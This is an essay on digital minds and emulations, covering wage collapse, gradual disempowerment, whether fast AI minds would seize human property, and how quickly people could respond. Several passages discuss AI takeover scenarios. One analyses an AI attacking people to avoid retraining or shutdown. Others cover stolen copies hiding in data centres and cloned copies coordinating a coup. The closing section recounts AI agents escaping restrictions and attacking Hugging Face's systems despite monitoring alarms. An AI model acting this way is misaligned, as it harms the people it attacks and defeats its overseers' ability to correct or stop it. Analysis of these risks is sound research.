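In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) disagreed about what Hanson's 1994 paper had claimed. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had written that emulations would put people out of work because they would be much more capable. Hanson replied that his main point was that "uploads will cost much less, not that they would be more capable".

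A few hundred emulated volunteers would barely affect wages if they could not be copied. Copying ends the shortage of skilled workers, and the cost of running each copy then determines how far wages can fall.

Speed contributes less to the loss of work. If an emulation's cost rises in proportion to its speed, as Hanson assumes, a faster emulated lawyer is no cheaper for the same amount of work. One running at a tenth of human speed would cost five cents an hour and could take any contract that was not urgent. Hanson even thought high speed might not be worth paying for at first, because people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, and the first emulations would have mainly biological ones. Once emulations worked mostly with one another, they could all adopt a faster pace.

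Speed would affect how soon people lost their work, because a fast emulation could finish years of training within days if it could learn from books and other fast minds. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson suggested that the whole transition could take five years or less.

Economists often answer fears about machines with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that even if machines do everything better, people can still gain by specialising in the work where they are least outmatched. This does not guarantee a living wage. If an emulation costs 50 cents an hour and does twice as much as a person, no employer would pay the person more than 25 cents an hour. Hanson compares people to horses, which lost almost all their transport work to cars. He adds that ordinary machines differ so much from people that each can be better at many jobs, whereas emulations are very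 close substitutes for people, so if they are much better at some jobs, they are probably better at most.

Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. He also told io9 that rich people might keep human servants as status symbols.

A government could set a minimum wage for emulations, but Hanson expects business to move to places without one, and employers to run hidden copies. In the debate with Hughes, he guessed that the unregulated wage might be a dollar a year and that regulators could not raise it more than tenfold. Hughes thought governments should limit the copying of emulations, and Hanson agreed that only such limits could keep wages high, since most possible copies would then never exist.

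### Living as owners

Hanson nevertheless expects people as a group to become rich. When the first emulations start work, people own all the land, companies and patents. The emulations spend most of their wages on renting hardware and repaying loans, and that money goes to the owners. People could stop working and live on their investments, as retired people do now, if the emulations respected their property.

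How well each person did would depend on how much they owned. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that about 60 per cent of income in the United States has gone to labour for over a century. The table starts with an average income of 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from property, and then assumes that all the wage income goes to owners instead.

| Wealth of someone on an average wage | Income before | Income after, if total output stays the same | Growth in output needed to break even |
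|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 | None |
| Half the average | 80 | 50 | 1.6 times |
| A tenth of the average | 64 | 10 | 6.4 times |
| Nothing | 60 | 0 | No growth is enough |

The situation in the last row is a serious problem, because the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 per cent of its wealth. Hanson told io9 that people without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that charity from emulations might consist of an offer to become one. He recommends making sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance. In 1994 he suggested taxing emulations and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose.

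Hughes wanted a guaranteed basic income, and asked Hanson to consider the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day. Hanson answered that it was unclear who the poor would be. If a million copies of one lawyer each worked 2,000 hours a year at 50 cents an hour, each would earn $1,000 and together they would earn $1 billion. A tax on them would fall on one very rich family or on a million paupers, depending on how the government counted them. Hughes admitted that he had no good answer. But uncertainty about whom to tax doesn't justify letting people who own no property starve.

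People could grow richer and still own a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose they begin with 90 per cent of all wealth and emulations with 10 per cent. People spend part of their returns or invest cautiously, so their wealth doubles every two months. Emulations reinvest everything and double theirs every month. After a year, people are 64 times richer, but their share has fallen to 12 per cent. Hanson expects something like this in the long run, because the lineages that reinvest most successfully can pay for the most copies. He warned readers who did not want to be copied that they might leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

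In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan objects to the word "marginalized". If subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of today's financial assets and housing, he writes, nobody would call them marginalised, even if they never ran a company. He is right about the beginning of the year in this example, but by the end the owners of the other 88 per cent would decide what most of the economy produced.

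### How fast an economy of emulations could grow

The faster the economy grows, the sooner income from property could replace lost wages. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month, which would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the world's present rate, the same growth would take about 280 years. Someone with a tenth of the average wealth would recover their old income in less than three months at Hanson's rate, and in about 63 years at the present rate.

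Caplan's review quotes two arguments for the estimate that the economy would double monthly. One starts from a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If other machines could make the rest as quickly, the printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if those parts took ten times longer, it would need five weeks. The other argument is that economies grew much faster after people took up farming, and faster again with industry, so a third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

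Caplan calls these arguments "astoundingly weak". He argues that local planning rules alone could prevent such growth, and that even the countries most welcoming to emulations would have plenty of other regulations. He adds that raw materials and suitable sites would run short, and that if emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate.

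In *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that a sceptic could have made the same case against the jumps to farming and to industry, which obstacles delayed until people overcame them. He also asked whether governments would keep their restrictions if removing them might allow a city or nation to dominate the world. Caplan replied in Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since faster change runs into more obstacles. He put the chance at one in a million at most, even if somebody built emulations.

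Hanson's history shows that growth can speed up enormously, but two earlier jumps are too few to predict the size of a third. The printer calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and chip factories that would have to double just as often. Energy would also become a problem within about a year, because the world uses roughly 20 terawatts, and 4,096 times as much would be nearly half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Getting ten times as much value from each unit of energy would extend this growth by only about three months. Hanson might accept this, since he expects the age of emulations to last just a year or two.

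Caplan did not calculate his odds either, and his claim that 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him is a guess. Economic growth of 30 per cent a year would be far below Hanson's forecast but still ten times today's rate.

The wage argument does not depend on any of these growth rates. If Hanson is right about wages and Caplan is right about growth, people with little property would be worse off than either of them expects, because they would lose their pay long before their investments could replace it.

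### Losing influence without emulations

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss that would occur if ordinary AI systems became better value than people for most kinds of work, even without emulations or unusually fast minds.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without people. Somebody can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages too. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has reason to educate people and keep them fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has lived without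 it.

AI could end the dependence of companies and governments on people without any system trying to seize power. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to companies that did not. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might ask the government to protect their jobs, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence both the government and public opinion.

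In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or become richer but lose control over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, even in a booming economy. A person whose wealth had grown 64-fold could still buy less food and housing than before if their prices had risen a hundredfold.

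Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments use oil money to provide citizens with public jobs, free health care and subsidies. But these two governments give citizens little say in how the country is run, so they are better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such wealth, though Norway still needs its workers.

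The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating technology as the main force in history. In its scenario, he says, every feedback loop makes the situation worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that real people would interpret what was happening and organise against it, as they have with earlier technologies. This could slow the process, reverse it or send different countries in different directions. However, he also thinks that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

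He is right that disempowerment would not happen automatically. But Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist, and they argue that resistance depends on bargaining power. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Opposition would therefore be most effective before machines had replaced most workers, when the harm was still hard to see. People might then pass laws to protect themselves later, although *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) casts doubt on whether such laws would last once people had lost their bargaining power.

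### Employment up to 2026

Companies can already copy a language model as freely as Hanson's lawyer could copy herself, so any early effect should appear in the jobs that these models do best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had fallen by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and had not responded by changing base pay, on which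 Hanson's mechanism would eventually have a large effect. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work may explain the decline instead, because many of the jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. When they estimated both effects together, using 243 million new hires in four countries, the effect of remote work remained while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring in Lambert and Schindler's data began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap persists when they control for remote work, and it has continued to widen. However, it shrinks when they control for education, and they do not claim that AI caused it.

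## Whether faster minds would take what people own

People who lost their wages and lived off what they owned would need somebody to enforce their claims, and digital minds might far outnumber them. Hanson sees reason for hope because digital minds would also need secure property rights to protect themselves from one another, and might not risk those rights to rob people.

### The argument from shared law

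In a passage of *The Age of Em* that he later defended on Overcoming Bias, Hanson hopes that ordinary people will become "the retirees of this new world". He thinks emulations may be reluctant to rob or kill people if both groups rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many emulations keep personal ties with people. He compares people to retirees choosing a foreign country to live in, who should care more about whether its inhabitants respect property than about whether they share the retirees' values.

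Suppose emulations cancelled all shares owned by biological people. An emulation that had lent money or rented out hardware would wonder whether its own claims were safe. Lenders would charge more, companies would invest less, and everyone would spend more on guarding what they had. If the damage was large enough, the emulations would end up poorer than if they had kept paying dividends to people who did nothing for them.

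Retirees today do little work and would be easy to overpower, yet they keep their property. But workers have other reasons to leave them alone, since retirees vote, many workers have retired parents, and most workers expect to retire themselves. An emulation would not expect to become a biological person, but it might expect to become slow, since Hanson thinks many emulations would retire to a lower speed. It would then have good reason to oppose a rule that let fast minds rob slow ones, but much less reason to oppose one that let them rob only biological people.

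The other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive says he thinks they don't seize it mainly because taking everything from one group of owners would destroy everyone else's trust in property.

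Alaska is also a small prize. Its wealth would give each of the other Americans about $3,000, which is less than 1 per cent of what the country owns. To see how much the size of the prize matters, let h be the share of all wealth that people own, and d the share that a seizure would destroy, counting lost future output. Digital minds own 1 − h before the seizure and 1 − d after it, so as a group they gain if

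d < h

In the earlier example of a fast-growing economy, people began with 90 per cent of all wealth and had 12 per cent a year later. At first, digital minds would gain from a seizure even if it destroyed 80 per cent of everything. A year later, they would lose from a seizure that destroyed 15 per cent. The temptation therefore falls as digital minds get richer, although their power to act on it presumably grows.

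This calculation treats digital minds as a single owner, but a small group of them could profit from a seizure that makes everyone else poorer. If a group that owns 1 per cent of all wealth seizes the 12 per cent that people own, and the resulting panic halves the value of everything, the group is six and a half times as rich as before. Shared law protects people only if the digital minds who would lose from a seizure can stop the ones who would gain.

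### Property rights for AI systems

An emulation of a former citizen might inherit a place in the legal system, but other artificial minds have none because the law treats them as their owners' property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes conflict more likely. They consider an AI system of very roughly human ability whose aims differ from its owner's. The owner will want to retrain it or switch it off. Because the AI expects this, it has a reason to disable people first, including any government that would side with the owner.

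Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a two-player game between people and AI. Attacking means permanently stopping the other side from pursuing its aims. The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off would be hard to believe, since people could break the promise once keeping it was no longer in their interest. The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to fight, because if one side broke it and won, the other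 would have no court to sue in.

The proposed solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI could then sell a vaccine design in exchange for computing time, in a deal small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

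Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only when δ is above 0.9994. An AI that valued each trade 0.1 per cent less than the last would value the whole series at 3,000 and prefer to attack. Speed could make the discounting steeper, because at s = 1,000 a mind that traded with people once a day would wait 2.7 subjective years between trades. It could avoid the wait, however, by trading with millions of people at once.

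Each side must also expect the other to keep trading. If lasting trade is worth V to each side, and p is the chance that the other side will trade rather than attack, trading is the better choice when

p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

Each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will keep the peace if V is 5,001, but only 17 per cent sure if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that the two sides could still attack each other, but argue that a law recognising AI rights would help both to expect peace.

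People would also still need something to sell, such as their labour. An AI that is short of chips can pay people to maintain its machines and save the chips for work that people can't do. But if it is short of energy, and uses less of it than a person would for the same work, it would see the energy used for people's food and heating as wasted, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the power supply. An emulation on present hardware, by contrast, would need at least a megawatt to run at human speed, about 400 times an average person's share of the world's energy use, so hiring people would save energy. That protection would disappear if emulations came to use less energy than people for the same work.

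Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight, or keep their activities private, since any of these could upset the balance of power. Their argument therefore applies best to minds that cannot improve themselves or copy themselves freely, two of the abilities that make digital minds unusual. It also excludes systems strong enough to be sure of defeating humanity, since such systems might need nothing from people.

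They cite studies of human conflicts to support the link between trade and peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases each group could hurt the other, so the studies are weaker evidence about how a much stronger group would treat one that could not fight back.

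In Guive's version of the argument, each owner respects property rights because the others do, so AI systems would have a reason to respect them even when people had nothing left to offer, including labour. Giving AI systems rights might also improve the systems, because if an AI could keep its wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building one that wanted to repay them.

### Robbing only outsiders

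Owners panic over a seizure only if they think they might be next. A strong coalition that excluded biological people could try to reassure its members by adopting a rule that allowed it to take property only from biological people.

Guive replies to this objection that an obvious line between two groups seldom leads to war, and that future conflicts might well be between groups that each include both people and AI systems. Another possible rule would protect only minds that are extremely good at cooperating. Guive answers that even very rational AI systems would have secrets from one another and trouble binding their future selves. Amazon is far more organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take the seller's property. But both are subject to a government stronger than either, and people might have no such protector.

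The objection has some historical support. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they owned and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, since a debtor imprisoned by the Inquisition could not repay a loan. The damage spread beyond the victims, which fits Hanson's argument. However, the king and the nobility could do little to stop it, and the Inquisition kept the proceeds while others bore much of the losses.

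In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokees and other peoples from land it had recognised as theirs in treaties. Guive argues that this also harmed Americans, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust their offers, which made later wars worse. But the settlers' own property remained reasonably secure and their economy grew quickly, so the example suggests that a society can rob outsiders for decades without frightening its own investors.

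Guive regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything left the colonists better off. They met a small population with no central authority to negotiate with, killed many of them in a brief war and removed the rest. Guive concludes that AI systems are more likely to rob people if human society suddenly meets a powerful and clearly separate AI society, and less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that include both humans and AIs. Even a gradual separation between fast emulations and humans might take very little clock time.

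### Caplan's calculation

Caplan's objection to Hanson is that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing people's property, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent. If q is the risk in each generation and n the number of generations, the chance of at least one seizure is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Caplan's figure requires about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39 per cent. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, s must be about 2,500. At s = 1,000, which Hanson takes as typical, a year contains 40 generations and the chance of a seizure is 18 per cent. At human speed, the same risk per generation would give about a 2 per cent chance in a century.

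Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He had called the survival of people's property "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling readers not to worry. He added that he could say little about what would follow the age of emulations, which he expects to last a year or two. In his reply to Hanson, Caplan wrote that the calculation made it likely that people would be "wiped out" within a year, and asked what was wrong with it.

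That summary is inaccurate, because a 39 per cent chance is less than even and Caplan calculated the risk of people losing their property, not the risk of their being killed. His calculation also assumes that the risk depends only on subjective time, is independent for each generation, and never changes. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails.

| Assumption about the risk | 40 generations | 100 generations |
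|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent in every generation, as Caplan assumes | 18% | 39% |
| Half of the risk depends on clock time instead | 10% | 22% |
| A one in ten chance that it is 5 per cent, otherwise zero | 9% | 10% |
| It starts at 0.5 per cent and falls by a twentieth each generation | 8% | 9% |
| It starts at 0.5 per cent and rises by a twentieth each generation | 46% | Almost certain |

Subjective time is a reasonable measure for the seizure of some property, such as shares and bank balances. These are records in computers, so emulated officials could debate, pass and carry out a law cancelling them at their own speed. Subjective time is less suitable for measuring a threat to kill billions of people, because that would require weapons or machines, which take clock time to build.

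Independence between generations is harder to defend. Emulations might have a culture that leads them to rob people sooner or later, or one that never does. In the table's third row, the average risk in the first generation is still 0.5 per cent, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the danger does not exist, so a long run of safe generations is evidence that the culture is peaceful. For any given average risk in the first generation, uncertainty about the true rate lowers the total risk across generations.

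Nobody knows whether institutions would get better or worse. Emulations would have centuries of subjective experience with their laws and could repair weaknesses as they found them. But Caplan expects the danger to grow. In his short assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that within a few generations emulations would have a separate identity and separate friends, while people lived on rents and contributed nothing. At s = 1,000, a generation of 25 years passes in nine days. To an emulation, ten seconds of a human friend's speech would last nearly three hours. The personal ties on which Hanson partly relies might not survive the first few weeks.

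However, emulations need not have generations in the human sense. An owner could keep starting new copies from the same saved state, and these would remember their human friends as if they had just left them. Caplan also thinks employers would copy unusually obedient, "robot-like" people, in which case he expects humans to remain in charge. His calculation is a warning about the more human emulations Hanson describes, not Caplan's own forecast.

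There is no evidence for the figure of 0.5 per cent, but the formula shows how reliable the law would have to be. With 40 generations in each year, keeping the risk below 1 per cent a year would require a risk per generation below about 0.025 per cent. At that rate, a seizure would happen about once in 100,000 subjective years, while written law has existed for about 4,000 years.

### Copies that act as one

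Shared law restrains digital minds because each has to worry about what the others will do. Shulman's superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, would worry about this much less.

Shulman expects such groups to win in an unregulated market. Their members accept deletion, so the group can keep running fresh copies of its best workers and discard failed experiments. It can also keep a valuable improvement to itself. An ordinary emulation with a profitable new skill would be tempted to copy itself until wages fell to the cost of hardware, and a company that owned the skill would need courts to prevent piracy. A superorganism's members share its aims, so they would not spread the skill against its interests. If other emulations earned barely enough to rent their computers, even a modest advantage would let the superorganism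 outbid them for those computers.

A government might ban such groups, but it would then have to compete with countries that allowed them. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. This would strongly deter a country of self-interested individuals, who would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss like its everyday deletions, because it could run new copies as soon as it had rebuilt the hardware. Recovering from a tenfold loss takes about 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months if hardware doubles every month, as Hanson forecasts the economy would.

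The example assumes that the saved copies survive, along with enough power stations and factories to rebuild. Biological people in either country would have no saved copies. A superorganism that didn't care about them could start a war that it expected to survive even if they didn't.

Superorganisms could also take over the enforcement of law. Shulman describes an army, a civil service and a police force staffed by copies of one trusted saved state, perhaps with a copy watching each of the other residents. Copies with the same loyalties would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution very reliably or maintain a permanent tyranny. Shulman suggests that rival groups might also enforce treaties through joint teams, restoring each inspector from a saved state afterwards so that it could not carry secrets home. People's property might then be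 safer than it is now, if the groups that wrote the treaty wanted to protect it.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that Shulman exaggerates the advantages of shared values. He points out that values tend to be more unified within a single brain than across a family or a species, and within a team or company than across a nation or the world. Cooperation brings large gains, but beings with identical values can still cooperate badly. Copies that adapt to different jobs will become different, and finding and removing the differences may take a lot of resources. If the group keeps restarting all its members from one central version, it may innovate slowly, because nobody knows an easy way to merge what a thousand specialists have learned into one mind.

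Hanson adds that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Even a superorganism would need property law to stop outsiders from stealing from its members or enslaving them, and applying that law among the members too would add little expense. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger loyal groups than people do, but sees no reason for one group to grow until it covers the world.

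His reply is more convincing for ordinary business than for a seizure of power. A company has to innovate for years, so a single rigid set of workers would hold it back. A coup may need only a few days of reliable obedience, and copies restored that morning and run at human speed would have little time to diverge. The group would need to control the courts and police only in the places where people kept their wealth, not across the whole world.

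Artificial minds might have this kind of unity from the beginning. Every copy of a trained model starts with the same weights, so a company that runs a million copies has a million nearly identical workers without any competition among lineages. Salib and Goldstein note that copies amount to a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. They add that easy coordination could remove the incentives their proposal depends on. But copies given different instructions may pursue different aims, and shared weights do not guarantee cooperation.

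### Emulation on slow and secure computers

How suddenly digital minds arrive also affects whether they would join the existing legal system or overpower it. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because computers would be slower then and its effects would be more gradual.

The argument concerns hardware overhang, the surplus of computing power that may exist by the time the first emulation works. Suppose computing has just become cheap enough for a large project to run one emulation in real time, but nobody can yet turn a brain scan into a working model. If the price of computing then halves every two years, each two-year delay doubles the number of emulations the same budget can run once a scan can be turned into a working model.

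| Delay before the final breakthrough | Emulations the same budget can run |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10 years | 32 |
| 20 years | About 1,000 |
| 40 years | About 1 million |

With no delay, only a few emulations would exist for years, and a government would have that time to decide whether they could vote, own property or copy themselves. After a delay of 40 years, there might be a million emulations before the government had passed a law on these questions.

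In Sandberg's 2014 model, the way the first emulations arrive also depends on whether hardware, neuroscience or scanning is ready last. If hardware comes last, years of successful animal emulations would give people plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may surprise a public that believes the field has stalled. If scanning comes last, owners may make many emulations from very few brains, which would make it easier for superorganisms to form.

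Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first emulations would then be copies of more people. This could conflict with their advice about speed. By the time neuroscientists understand the scanned brains, computers may have been improving for decades, and a varied population of emulations could arrive all at once.

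AI companies have already built part of the overhang. The largest data centre operating in September 2026 could run about 950 emulations at human speed if each needed one megawatt, the lowest estimate, but it could not run one at the roadmap's middle estimate. An overhang is more certain for artificial minds, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the company that trains the first very capable model will own enough hardware to run many copies.

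Early emulation would also have drawbacks. Governments would have less time to prepare, and faster research on brains might help AI developers before anyone had emulated a person. The gradual period that slow computers allow might also be short if the first emulations helped to design better chips.

Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the risk to computer security, concluding that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in computing power, and more likely to destabilise international politics if computing power is easy to steal. An emulation that steals hardware can copy itself as fast as it finds machines to break into, without first earning the money to pay for them. If the number of stolen copies doubled every day, one copy would become about a billion in 30 days. Honest emulations would also be in danger, since a thief who took over their computers could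 delete them, alter them or force them to work.

Whether computers can be made secure also affects how openly researchers should work. If they can, open methods and software would make emulation safer, because no single group could keep it to itself, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness might help thieves. In 2014 Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness because they saw some reasons to think computers could be made secure.

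Events in 2026 make that harder to believe of computers as people run them now. AI agents repeatedly got past restrictions set by their developers, and some broke into other organisations' machines. The companies that failed to prevent this were well funded, and their staff knew that the agents were good at breaking into computers. AI can also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, but many owners take weeks or months to install a fix.

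Breaking into a computer is still much easier than keeping control of a lot of computing power for a long time. On the earlier estimates, an emulation would need thousands of closely connected chips and at least a megawatt of electricity, and the machine's owner would soon notice somebody else using it. An artificial mind may need only one rack of chips, so a stolen copy could hide much more easily among a data centre's ordinary customers.

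## Whether people could notice and respond in time

The longer a stolen copy hides in a data centre, the more it can do before anybody stops it. Digital minds outpace people when they act, see the result and adjust several times before people finish a single response. If people take a time R to respond, the number of rounds the other side completes is

rounds = R / (w + t/s)

where t is how long a person would spend thinking in each round, and w is the waiting that faster thinking cannot remove. Suppose people need a week to respond, and each round of an attack takes eight hours of human-speed thought and one hour of waiting. An attacker who never slept would complete about 19 rounds at human speed, 93 at s = 10 and 167 at s = 1,000. An organisation that needs a week to respond is therefore in trouble even against tireless attackers who think no faster than people do.

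### How long a response takes

To respond to a threat, people have to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. The times in this table are rough assumptions for a person answering an alarm on a computer, a company dealing with a break-in, and a legislature passing a new law.

| | Person | Company | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 minute | 1 day | 6 months |
| Understanding | 5 minutes | 3 days | 6 months |
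| Deciding | 2 minutes | 1 day | 1 year |
| Acting | 2 minutes | 2 days | 1 year |
| *Total* | *10 minutes* | *7 days* | *3 years* |
| Total in subjective time, s = 10 | 1.7 hours | 10 weeks | 30 years |
| Total in subjective time, s = 1,000 | 7 days | 19 years | 3,000 years |

Three years is a realistic timescale for a complicated law. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency that everybody has noticed. The US Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

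Preparation also saves time. A driver who sees a child run into the road can brake within a second or two because they already know what to do.

### The slow-motion comparison

The AI researcher Andrew Critch found that when he told people one story of how AI might go wrong, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, he suggests first showing them a slow-motion video of people on a railway platform, who hardly seem to move, and then asking them to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people for a year. Critch had tried the argument informally on about 30 people, and his impression was that the half who saw the video spent much longer thinking up dangers of their own.

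A commenter calculated from the frame rates that the video is probably slowed down about 26 times, not 100 times as Critch believed. This makes the video more relevant to present AI, because 26 is close to the speedup of 30 calculated earlier for an agent on the fastest hardware. Critch's figure of 10 million compares the speed of transistors with that of neurons, not the speeds of whole minds.

The video shows how little a person can do while a fast mind thinks, but it slows the train as much as the passengers. A fast mind would find its own vehicles and robots equally slow. Another commenter notes that making a drone fly 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A third replies that a fast mind could still consider every sentence from several angles without the listener hearing a pause. Critch accepts that speed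 is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger. The video also leaves out the locks, alarms and automatic switches that people can set up in advance, which can work without waiting for anyone to react.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets already have switches of this kind. At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, a firm's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of large American companies. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 of them, worth roughly $1.9 billion, and prices were falling rapidly. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

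The exchange had decided in advance when trading should stop, so nobody had to work out what was wrong with the market in five seconds, which nobody can do. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the pause helped even though the original seller carried on. Understanding the crash took much longer. According to the SEC (2010), the American stock market regulator, its staff and those of the futures regulator published a preliminary report after 12 days and their joint findings on 1 October, 148 days after the crash.

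The five-second pause applied only to the E-Mini, but buyers of many individual shares also disappeared that afternoon. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a wider rule that the SEC approved in June. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, which gave people time to see what was happening. A program running at s = 1,000 would have 83 subjective hours to think during the halt, but it could not trade that share.

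Trading halts work because trades have to go through exchanges that follow the halt rules. If a digital mind could act through many computer networks, companies and people, there would be no single point where humans could stop it.

### Two incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* notes that the agents gained administrator control of several groups of the company's computers in under 13 hours. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 recorded actions from 9 to 13 July, or only two or three a minute. A person could keep up that rate for an hour or so, but not for four days and nights.

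OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test of the agents' hacking ability but advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alarm on 5 July, they took the affected system offline and repaired it, then resumed such tests two days later.

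Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a new alarm on 19 July.

That last alarm came at 12:03 Universal Time on 19 July, 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the agents at 17:37. OpenAI's timeline records eight more steps by the agents in those five and a half hours. They took the last one, solving a problem from the test, three minutes before the shutdown began. This part of the incident fits the definition of being outpaced.

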